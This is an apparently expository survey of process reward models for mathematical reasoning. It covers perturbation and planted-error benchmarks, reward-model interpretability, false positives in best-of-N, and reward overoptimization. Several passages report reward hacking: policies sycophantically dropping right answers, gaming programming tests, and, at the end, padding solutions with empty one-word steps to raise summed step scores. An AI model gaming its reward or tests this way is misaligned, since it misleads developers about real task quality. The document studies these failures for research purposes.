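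Activations come from ordinary inputs and can suggest explanations that nobody had proposed. However, they may also contain information, such as the length of a step, that the score does not depend on. To show that the score depends on a piece of information, researchers have to alter the activations or the final layer and measure how the score changes.

### Solutions without their questions

The best-known editing study is *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025). It tested two Skywork step scorers, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two models based on Llama 3.1 (a step scorer and an outcome reward model). For the step scorers, it used only the final step's score.

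They removed the question, swapped it for one from another problem, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also cut the first half of each solution's steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

The smaller Skywork scorer rated 32 solutions per problem before and after each edit, and each change reported here is the absolute difference between the two scores. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Cutting the second half of the steps often changed them more than cutting the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed them more than any other cut. Of the edits to the question, changing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K. The ranking of solutions also stayed closest to the original when only the question was missing.

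The accuracies below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork scorers chose among 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and the Llama models among eight by a much weaker policy with 1 billion parameters. (Two of the published averages for the larger Skywork scorer do not match the benchmark results behind them, so the table has recalculated values.)

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama step scorer | Llama outcome model |
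|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 67.4% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| Question removed | 66.1% | 67.2% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5% | 66.4% | 30.8% | 32.2% |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6% | 65.5% | 29.7% | 32.6% |
| Question swapped | 65.4% | 64.5% | 23.2% | 24.0% |

The smaller Skywork scorer chose solutions almost as well without the question as with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend mainly on whether a solution is coherent and complete, and very little on whether it follows from the question.

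There is another explanation. Solutions usually restate the problem as they go. The first three steps of the coat solution mention the price, the discount and the tax rate, and a reader could reconstruct most of the question from them. Without the question *x*, the best possible score for a solution *s* is an average over the questions it might be answering,

$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid s) = \sum_x \Pr(x \mid s)\,\Pr(c = 1 \mid x, s),$$

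where *c* is 1 if the solution is correct. If the solution leaves only one plausible question, the sum has one term and the score stays the same. A perfect judge would therefore also do well on this test. It would fail only on solutions that misread the question and then reason correctly, such as one that starts from a price of 90 euros.

The swapped questions help decide between the two explanations. A scorer that ignored the question would choose equally well when given the wrong question. Instead, both Llama models fell slightly below the policy's own accuracy and the larger Skywork scorer lost nearly all of its gain, so these models do compare the solution with the question. A perfect judge would also have lost its gain, because every solution is wrong for a swapped question, which leaves no basis for ranking them. Similarly, changing the numbers in the question makes a correct solution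 wrong, so its score should change a lot.

The smaller Skywork scorer kept about half of its gain when given the wrong question, which suggests that it partly ranks solutions by features unrelated to the problem. But half of its gain is one percentage point, and the results are noisy. For example, removing the question raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 85.4% to 86.0%.

The loss from removing the question also looks small partly because the scorers could improve only slightly on the Qwen policy. With the weaker policy, the Llama step scorer lost 1.9 points of its 8.2-point gain, and the outcome model lost 3.0 points of its 10.4-point gain. So the question matters more than the headline comparison suggests, and the experiments do not show that the scorers are unable to follow an argument. A sharper test would use solutions that misread the question but contain no other mistake.

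### The same step at greater length

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened solution steps without changing their meaning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model reword them more verbosely. The longer versions consistently scored higher. A verbose rewording might deserve a slightly higher score if it spells out reasoning that the original left implicit, but duplicated text doesn't, because it adds no reasoning.

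The researchers describe two routes from a step to its score. One runs through the step's correctness and the other through its length. A scorer could pick up the second route in training because very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning, which makes length a rough sign of correctness. To block it, they replace the score *r* with

$$r^* = (r - c)\,\sigma(b) - \alpha \ell,$$

where ℓ is the length of the step, *b* is the output of a small network trained to track length, and *c* and α are constants.

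This correction raised best-of-16 accuracy on solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy from 57.9% to 60.1% with the scorer unchanged, and to 61.5% when the scorer and the small network were trained together. If length were mostly a useful sign, accuracy would have fallen. With joint training, the chosen solutions were 41% shorter. Subtracting the length term alone raised accuracy only to 58.2%, and the full method gained about one point for two weaker policies. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) also runs perturbation tests on process reward models.

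### Planted errors

Editing solutions can also show which kinds of fault a scorer misses. For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct, human-labelled solutions from PRM800K so that each contained a specified kind of fault. The benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels. A typical solution has 13 steps, two of them faulty. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the changes correct, so a few percent of the labels are probably wrong.

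There are eight kinds of fault. A ninth category contains alternative correct solutions, to see whether scorers accept an unfamiliar route. The score combines F1 on right steps with F1 on wrong steps, and random guessing gets 50. These are the averages for 14 open process reward models, alongside human results on a smaller sample:

| Planted fault | Process reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary steps | 50.5 | 80.2 |
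| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 81.7 |
| Missing condition or premise | 54.4 | 81.6 |
| Rule that is valid elsewhere but not here | 56.3 | 81.3 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 82.1 |
| Statement that contradicts known facts | 61.5 | 84.8 |
| False statement made with great confidence | 64.2 | 86.1 |
| None (alternative correct solution) | 95.3 | 96.2 |

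The scorers' training partly explains the two lowest results. An unnecessary step can be true, so training on correctness doesn't teach a scorer to mark it down. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer, the best of the 14 overall, got 78.6 on confident falsehoods but 50.4 on unnecessary steps.

A missing premise is a more serious failure because it can make the conclusion wrong, and it may be hard to detect because every remaining line can look normal. The scorers generally did better on false sentences than on faults in how true sentences fit together, although their results on contradictions between steps are in the middle of the table.

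High scores on the alternative solutions are limited evidence of a scorer's accuracy, since a scorer that approved everything would also do well there. Two scorers came close to approving everything. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the right steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones, and an 8-billion-parameter scorer from the RLHFlow project caught only 13.0% of the wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) calls this tendency overcredit bias. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter scorer had the opposite tendency, catching 79.7% of the wrong steps but accepting only 30.1% of the right ones.

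Step scorers, including ReasonEval-7B and the one released with *Math-Shepherd*, also found errors more reliably the later they occurred in a solution, whereas proprietary language models prompted to act as judges found them about equally well at any position.

Song and colleagues also compared seven scorers' benchmark results with their best-of-8 accuracy and found a rank correlation of −0.05. The *Math-Shepherd* scorer was the worst of the seven at detecting planted faults (47.0) but the second best at choosing solutions (74.3%). This agrees with the Qwen team's finding that the two skills can diverge, but it is weak evidence by itself. All seven best-of-8 results lay between 72.7% and 75.1%, so small random differences could easily have changed their order.

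### Right answers and valid steps

Planted errors are artificial, and GPT-4o may leave traces that a policy's own mistakes lack. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a policy's natural output instead. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote several solutions to each mathematics or programming problem. A program checked the final answers. Human raters, helped by arithmetic checkers and code execution, rated the validity of the reasoning from 0 to 1. The researchers compared both measures with the rewards from a plain answer check and from two process reward models, including the Qwen scorer trained on PRM800K.

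The rewards correlated much more strongly with whether the final answer was correct than with whether the steps were valid. This is true by definition for the answer check, so the result is informative only for the two learned models. Solutions with sound reasoning but a wrong answer received rewards close to those of thoroughly bad solutions, and solutions with flawed reasoning but a right answer scored about as well as good ones.

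The near-misses are ambiguous evidence. A solution with nine valid steps and a slip in the tenth is 90% valid, but under the minimum rule even a perfect scorer would give it a score near zero. The lucky guesses are clearer evidence of a flaw in the scorer, because they contain a mistake that a good scorer should mark down. The same Qwen scorer had also missed most such mistakes in the Qwen team's own test.

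The paper attributes this bias in process reward models to training data filtered by final answer. That explanation fits scorers trained on rollouts better than this one, which was trained on human labels for individual steps. This scorer's bias may arise simply because solutions that reach the right answer contain fewer mistakes on average and may look more orderly.

### Inside reward models

Nearly all the work on the internals of reward models concerns outcome reward models, usually ones trained on human preferences between whole responses. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examined eight of these, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters. Each computes its score as $r = w^\top h$, where *h* is the vector of final-layer activations and *w* is a vector of learned weights.

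The researchers collected pairs of responses to the same question, one good and one with a planted fault such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. The two had similar length and structure. For each kind of fault, they took the pairs in which the reward model preferred the faulty response and averaged the difference between the two activation vectors. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v* that goes with being misled. They then edited the weights:

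$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w,$$

where *P* projects onto the space spanned by the directions for the faults they had chosen to correct. The effect along any one of these directions is

$$w_{\text{new}}^\top v = (1-\alpha)\,w^\top v.$$

At α = 1, the score does not depend on the direction, so the two responses in a misleading pair get the same score on average. When α is above 1, the score falls as the activations move in that direction. The values chosen for the eight models were all between 1.10 and 2.50, so the edited models penalise these features.

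The edit changes the score itself, which shows that the score depends on these directions. Preference for the good response rose by 21.1 percentage points on the targeted faults. It changed much less on the other faults, where it fell slightly for three of the eight models.

It is less clear what the directions represent. The researchers estimated a "style" direction by comparing the activations for long and short good responses. It overlapped with the fault directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.40, where 1 would mean identical), but removing it alone did not help on average. Removing only the part of each fault direction that did not overlap with style raised preference for the good response by 5.3 points, compared with 16.7 for removing the whole direction. The misleading feature is evidently not style alone, but the rest of it has no simple description in the study.

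In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the activations just before a preference model's output layer. One policy learned to get high rewards by exploiting that model while evading the detector, and the detector learned to tell the policy's responses from good ones. They then trained a new policy, multiplying each reward by a factor that shrank towards zero when the detector flagged exploitation. Sycophancy was measured as giving up a right answer when the user disagrees. Its rate was 36.4% for the Llama-3.1-8B policy, compared with 67.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Gaming of programming tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4%.

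Retraining the reward model on the exploitative responses helped less, giving rates of 43.1% and 32.3%. The activations therefore contain usable information about exploitation that the reward model's score does not reflect, although the detector also outputs a number without an explanation.

Sparse autoencoders aim for features that people can name. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of features *z*, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and reconstructs the original from that list. One version of its training loss is

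$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, $\lVert z \rVert_0$ counts the non-zero features and λ sets the price of each. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Three studies apply sparse autoencoders to outcome reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a few features. *SteerRM* (2026) finds formatting features by comparing paired responses with different surface styles, then suppresses those features in existing models without retraining. *SAFER* (2025) identifies safety-related features in a preference model and uses them to corrupt or clean the model's training data.

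*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) comes closer to step-by-step reasoning, though its rewards also apply to whole completions. It compares 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning. The median length was 1,211 words for the high-reward pieces and 453 for the low-reward ones, so a feature that separates the two groups might respond to reasoning quality, to length, or to whether the solution was finished.

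None of these studies examined a step scorer, and Song and colleagues list the lack of hidden-state analysis as a limitation of their work. The methods should in principle carry over, since a step scorer also computes its score from a final layer of activations. However, the features may not carry over, because a step scorer learns from labels for correctness or success, not directly from people's preferences among responses.

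### Locating an error and explaining it

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) uses two solutions from the *Math-Shepherd* data to illustrate how step scores can locate an error. The scores from its own scorer are high until the first error, where they drop sharply and then stay low. An outcome model's scores fluctuate without following the errors, and the Process Q-value Model sometimes gives high scores after a fatal mistake. Two chosen examples cannot show how often these patterns occur.

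Even a well-placed drop leaves the reader to guess what is wrong, and such guesses are risky. In an example from Song and colleagues, a solution has to multiply two sines, but a planted error makes it use the formula for adding them. The benchmark labels steps 8 to 15 as wrong. Here are some of the scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Step | What it does | ReasonEval-7B | *Math-Shepherd* scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
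| 4 | Rewrites the product correctly | 20.5 | 76.9 |
| 8 | Decides to use the formula for a sum | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| 9 | States that formula correctly | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| 12 | Evaluates it incorrectly | 49.2 | 73.8 |
| 13 | Simplifies the incorrect result | 35.1 | 73.8 |
| 15 | States the right final answer without deriving it | 6.3 | 35.8 |

ReasonEval-7B's scores stay high when the solution goes wrong at step 8 and fall only when the calculation becomes false at step 12. Checking whether each line is true, but not whether it is relevant, would explain this pattern but not the score of 20.5 for step 4, which is both true and relevant. The *Math-Shepherd* scorer's scores barely change until step 15. They may drop there because the derivation is missing, or only because the step states a final answer, which often gets this scorer's lowest score anyway.

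## Why does optimisation find a scorer's mistakes?

Suppose a policy solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, and a scorer accepts every correct solution but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the scorer accepts all 100 correct solutions and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. It has judged 98% of the attempts correctly, but someone who uses only the solutions it accepts will be using wrong ones 66% of the time.

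Simple selection is enough to produce this effect. Reinforcement learning can make it worse by making wrongly accepted solutions more common. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues analyse both cases in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. They argue that false positives do much more harm than false negatives, which are correct steps or solutions that the scorer rates as wrong.

### Mostly positive labels

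Agrawal and colleagues trace the false positives partly to training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. One wrong step makes a solution wrong, so a typical wrong solution still contains several correct steps.

Cross-entropy training pushes scores towards the average label of similar steps, so this imbalance produces high scores wherever the scorer cannot distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. If 73% of the steps in such a group are correct, they all score about 0.73 and pass a threshold of 0.5, so the incorrect 27% are all false positives.

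The imbalance in PRM800K came largely from how OpenAI collected the data. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gathered about 95% of the labels by showing annotators the wrong solutions that their current scorer rated most highly. The annotators stopped at the first wrong step. In this phase, 13.2% of the solutions and 74.1% of the steps were correct. The figures were 85.1% and 58.6% in a small earlier phase, when annotators compared several versions of each step and continued from a good one. Choosing convincing wrong solutions did make the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random, in experiments with smaller models.

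Agrawal and colleagues mainly study the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter scorer. On PRMBench, the benchmark of planted errors, it accepts 95.4% of the correct steps but rejects only 30.7% of the wrong ones. PRM800K cannot be the direct cause, because Zhang and colleagues trained this scorer on their own filtered labels. Those labels may be similarly skewed towards correct steps, since the team also deleted every step after the first mistake.

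PRMBench probably overstates the problem for mathematical mistakes, because it also counts redundant and circular steps as wrong. On ProcessBench, which contains mistakes that policies made themselves, the same scorer located the first error in 72% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and 55% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Both rates are much better than 31%, but the scorer still misses many errors that a search could find.

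### A limit on best-of-N

To see how false positives affect best-of-N, consider a scorer that only accepts or rejects each solution. Best-of-N draws *N* independent solutions and picks one at random from those the scorer accepts. Let *p* be the share of the policy's solutions that are correct and *a* the share of wrong solutions that the scorer accepts. Suppose for now that the scorer accepts every correct solution.

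If *p* is 0.2, then 100 solutions contain 20 correct ones and 80 wrong ones. With *a* = 0.3, the scorer accepts the 20 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones, so a random choice among them is correct 20 times in 44, or 45% of the time. With *a* = 0.05 it accepts only four wrong ones, and the figure is 20 in 24, or 83%. In general, as *N* grows, the chance of a correct choice approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)a}.$$

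Drawing more samples doesn't change the expected ratio of correct to wrong solutions in the accepted pool. A larger *N* helps only by making the pool less likely to be empty. With *p* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.3, the scorer accepts 44% of solutions, so the pool is empty less than 1% of the time at *N* = 8. Accuracy is 45.0% with eight samples and would be 45.5% with a million.

False negatives have a different effect if there are no false positives. Suppose the scorer rejects every wrong solution and also half of the correct ones. Each sample then has a 10% chance of being both correct and accepted. The chance of finding at least one such solution is 57% with eight samples and 99.5% with 50. Since every accepted solution is correct, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, and the false negatives only increase the number of samples needed.

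Agrawal and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on reducing false positives. But their comparison sets one kind of error to zero each time, and real scorers make both. If the scorer accepts a share *T* of correct solutions, the limit becomes

$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)a} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{a}{T}}.$$

Once a scorer makes any false positives, false negatives also lower the limit, because they remove correct solutions from the pool. With *p* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.3, reducing *T* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the limit from 45% to 29%. For a given *p*, the limit depends only on the ratio of *a* to *T*.

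*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the same dependence on the ratio and uses it to analyse verifiers that can give different verdicts on the same solution. Taking the majority of many checks can raise or lower the limit. In one example with *p* = 0.4, it lowers the limit from 56% to 50%, because some wrong solutions that usually pass a single check always pass the majority vote. A step scorer normally gives the same score each time, so repeating its check changes nothing.

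The ratio also connects errors on steps to errors on solutions. Suppose a solution passes only if the scorer accepts every step, and errors on different steps are independent. With the PRMBench rates, a correct ten-step solution passes 62% of the time and one with a single wrong step passes 45% of the time, a ratio of 0.73. At *p* = 0.2, best-of-N accuracy could then never exceed 26%, only slightly better than the 20% from taking the first solution. Real searches do better, partly because wrong solutions often contain several detectable mistakes and partly because a step scorer gives graded scores instead of yes or no.

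With graded scores, a larger *N* also makes the selection stricter, because the best of 1,000 solutions usually scores higher than the best of 10. Accuracy keeps improving as *N* grows if most of the very highest-scoring solutions are correct, but eventually falls if most are wrong. Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions per problem, and their step scorer's lead over an outcome model and majority voting widened as *N* increased. So a scorer with some false positives can still be useful in a large search.

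Hard problems are more vulnerable because *p* is small. With *a* = 0.05, the limit for a yes-or-no scorer is 83% at *p* = 0.2 but only 17% at *p* = 0.01. Two studies found this pattern with other imperfect verifiers. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), experts rechecked accepted solutions to mathematics problems, and the share of false positives was higher on problems that had needed more attempts. Language model judges underestimated this share. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), false positives on programming problems also became more common with more attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for Code Llama. If accepting a wrong program does enough harm relative to the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts is zero.

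### A policy that moves towards high scores

In best-of-N, a rare mistake stays rare in the samples, but reinforcement learning can make it common. To limit the change, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, usually the policy before training. The penalty keeps the policy from abandoning its earlier behaviour for a small gain in reward. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a choice among possible next steps *s* is

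$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_s \pi(s)\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies agree, and it rises quickly when the new policy often produces steps that the reference policy rarely produced. Training then maximises the average score minus *b* times this divergence, where *b* sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one step to another brings no gain. This means that $r(s) - b\log\big(\pi(s)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\big)$ must be the same for every step, which gives

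$$\pi^*(s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\,e^{r(s)/b}}{\sum_{s'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s')\,e^{r(s')/b}}.$$

Each step keeps its original probability multiplied by an exponential of its score, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy writes a flawed step 1% of the time, and the scorer gives that step 0.95. The other possible steps are all correct and score 0.5. The flawed step's probability under the best policy depends on *b* as follows:

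| Penalty strength *b* | Probability of the flawed step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 8.7% |
| 0.1 | 48% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

At *b* = 0.1, the flawed step's score advantage of 0.45 multiplies its odds by $e^{4.5}$, or about 90. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.71, so training would look successful to a developer watching only the reward, even though the chance of a correct step drops from 99% to 52%.

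A false negative of the same size does much less damage here. Suppose the scorer gives 0.5 to the flawed step and to one of two equally likely correct steps, but wrongly gives 0.05 to the other correct step. At *b* = 0.1, the policy nearly stops writing the underrated step and switches mostly to the other correct one. The flawed step's probability rises only from 1% to 2%. The damage would be much greater if the underrated step were the only correct one, because the policy would have no other correct step to switch to.

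The formula describes the end point of ideal training on one choice, where only the immediate score counts. Actual training learns from samples and usually stops earlier. If the reference policy writes a flawed step once in a billion attempts, training may never sample it and so never reinforce it. If the policy writes the step in 1% of attempts, it will appear many times in an ordinary training run.

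### Rising scores and falling quality

Researchers first measured this effect carefully in outcome reward models. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's choices between pairs of responses to general instructions. They then optimised against a proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

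The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gains in gold score fitted two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of α and β for each method. The constant α describes the early gain and β the loss that comes with further optimisation. For best-of-N the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain disappears about 2.7 times further out.

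The KL divergence of best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 5.9 at *N* = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to that point, and it still fit when they tested it with *N* up to 60,000, where the divergence is 10. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so withstood more optimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence, although they tried only two policy sizes.

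Their explanation separates two effects, the first of which is ordinary noise. If the proxy score equals quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a high score partly selects for positive noise. When the noise varies as much as the quality does, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality on average. The proxy therefore overstates the gain in quality, but selecting for a higher score never lowers quality on average.

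The decline needs a further explanation, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to distribution shift. A feature that correlates with quality in the training data, such as length, may no longer do so in the unusual responses that optimisation produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process for reward models in general. Strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. A test on ordinary solutions contains few such outputs, so high accuracy on it is weak evidence that the scorer judges them correctly.

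The experiments also cast doubt on the KL penalty as a remedy. In reinforcement learning, it raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. Its effect on quality was much like that of stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings. The researchers expect retraining the proxy on fresh responses to help more. Based on their curve, they predict that splitting a distance *d* into *k* rounds of retraining adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score if the constants stay the same from round to round, but they did not measure this gain.

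Later work found the same pattern in other methods. Direct alignment methods train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length during training did not prevent win rates from declining. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between training steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 test examples fell from 50% to 33%.

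Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that, for *M* comparisons and a permitted divergence *K*, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

Once the divergence *K* passes about log *M*, the *M* comparisons provide no more information about quality to guide further optimisation. For best-of-N, *K* is close to log *N* − 1, so ten times as much data supports a search over about ten times as many samples. But the gain grows very slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

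The proof assumes independent, normally distributed rewards. To test the formula on real models, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They chose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. Growth with log *M* explained 99.0%, growth with $\sqrt{M}$ 80.3%, and growth with *M* 57.1%. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the responses using the KL formula above, but they did not train a policy.

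Gao and colleagues, the direct alignment study, and Aouad and colleagues all judged complete responses. We cannot apply their constants to step scorers, which learn from different labels and can influence each step of a search. The explanation for the decline still applies, because it requires only an imperfect learned score and a policy that optimisation can push away from the training data.

### Training on comparisons

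Under the KL formula, the balance between a correct step $s^+$ and a wrong step $s^-$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{\pi^*(s^+)}{\pi^*(s^-)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^-)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s^+) - r(s^-)}{b}\right).$$

Adding 0.2 to both scores would change nothing. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train the scorer on that difference. Their method, PRISM, uses pairs of steps that follow the same problem and the same earlier steps, with the loss

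$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(s^+) - r(s^-)\big).$$

Suppose a correct step scores 0.85 and a subtly wrong alternative scores 0.80. Cross-entropy gives the wrong step a loss of 1.61, about ten times that of the correct step, and pushes its score strongly towards zero. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this can also suppress the valid reasoning the two steps share, whereas the contrastive loss only widens the gap between their scores. They add that the policy only needs the steps ranked correctly. That is true when choosing the highest-scoring step, but in reinforcement learning the size of the gap also matters. At *b* = 0.1, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds in favour of the correct step by only 1.65.

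PRM800K yielded about 26,000 usable pairs. To get more, the researchers took a later step from a solution and used it as the wrong choice at an earlier point. In the coat problem, "The customer pays 66 euros" would be the wrong choice straight after the discount, because nothing yet supports it. This method raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. It also trains the scorer to mark down true statements that come too early, which could penalise a policy that legitimately skips steps.

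Training starts with pairs that the scorer already separates widely and moves on to closer ones. The method leaves out pairs that the scorer ranks in the wrong order, on the grounds that they are too difficult to learn from reliably. Those pairs include some of the scorer's worst false positives, so the method has to correct these errors indirectly, by training on easier pairs.

The PRMBench results for the Qwen scorer show how much each part contributed:

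| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original scorer | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Contrastive loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| The same, from easy to hard pairs | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Training on pairs with the usual cross-entropy loss reduced false positives by only 2.3 points, even though pairs contain as many wrong steps as correct ones. Correcting the label imbalance was evidently not enough, at least for a scorer that had already learned from other data. The contrastive loss reduced false positives more, with less than a tenth as many pairs.

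A scorer can always accept fewer wrong steps by scoring everything lower. Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM did more than lower the scores on PRMBench, because it improved the trade-off between accepting wrong steps and rejecting correct ones across a range of thresholds. The benefit is less clear on ProcessBench. For MATH problems, the retrained scorer located the first mistake in 72.6% of solutions that contained one, up from 67.0%, but it passed only 82.0% of error-free solutions, down from 91.1%. The combined F1 score hardly changed on GSM8K and MATH, and it fell by one to two points on the two olympiad-level sets.

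The retrained scorer chose better solutions, with reported improvements of up to 22% in guided search and 33% in best-of-N. The gains were particularly large on solutions by a Llama policy from outside the Qwen family. The MATH tests used just 100 problems, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each solution's reward with the rewards of other solutions to the same problem. These are the policy's accuracies after training with each scorer:

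| Benchmark | Original scorer | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% |
| MATH-500 | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| Minerva | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Olympiad | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AIME | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy trained with PRISM did substantially better on GSM8K than the one trained with the other scorer, but slightly worse on Minerva and the olympiad problems. The table omits the policy's accuracy before training, so it doesn't show whether training with either scorer improved the policy.

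Even after PRISM, the scorer accepts nearly half of the wrong steps in PRMBench and rejects three times as many correct steps as it did before. The ratio of false to true acceptances falls from 0.73 to 0.54. In the earlier example, where 20% of solutions are correct and each wrong solution has one wrong step, this raises the best-of-N limit from 26% to 32%.

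## What happens when a policy is rewarded with the sum of its step scores?

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the total reward over a solution, so a policy rewarded with its step scores gains from every extra step that scores above zero. It can raise its reward by adding such steps even if the scorer judges every step correctly.

Suppose a policy solves the coat problem in three steps, which score 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, and then writes "Check: 60 + 6 = 66" twenty times. If each of these true but redundant lines scores 0.90, the total rises from 2.83 to 20.83, although the answer hasn't changed. Padding can also raise the total of a wrong solution. The mistaken five-step solution had a total of 3.03, and twenty more lines at only 0.40 each would bring it to 11.03, almost four times the total of the unpadded correct solution.

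A verifiable reward does not stop the policy from adding filler lines, because the policy receives that reward only once. If a right answer earns *w* and each filler line scores *m*, then *n* filler lines earn more than the answer when *n* exceeds *w*/*m*. For *w* = 5, that takes six lines at 0.90 or 26 lines at 0.20.

If the scorer was trained on rollouts, a high score for a repeated check is correct, because the score estimates the policy's chance of success and a harmless extra line doesn't change that chance. The problem is that the sum counts the same chance again at every line. If steps were rewarded for progress, meaning the change in the chance of success, each of the twenty checks would earn nothing.

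### A policy that wrote empty steps

Jiaxuan Gao's group at Tsinghua University (not the Gao, Schulman and Hilton of the previous section) gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on mathematics problems. The step scorer started from the same model and learned from hard rollout labels, with eight completions per step. The policy received 5 for a correct final answer plus the score of each step, with a KL penalty.

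During training the solutions became much longer and had many more steps. Most of the new steps were short and did nothing towards solving the problem. Later, the policy wrote steps that consisted of a single word or an emoji. One question asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, and so on. These are some of the steps in the policy's reply, with their scores:

| Step | Score |
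|---|---|
| Understand pattern. | 0.98 |
| Establish formula. | 0.96 |
| Solve. | 0.93 |
| Step ready. | 0.12 |
| Step nothing. | 0.13 |

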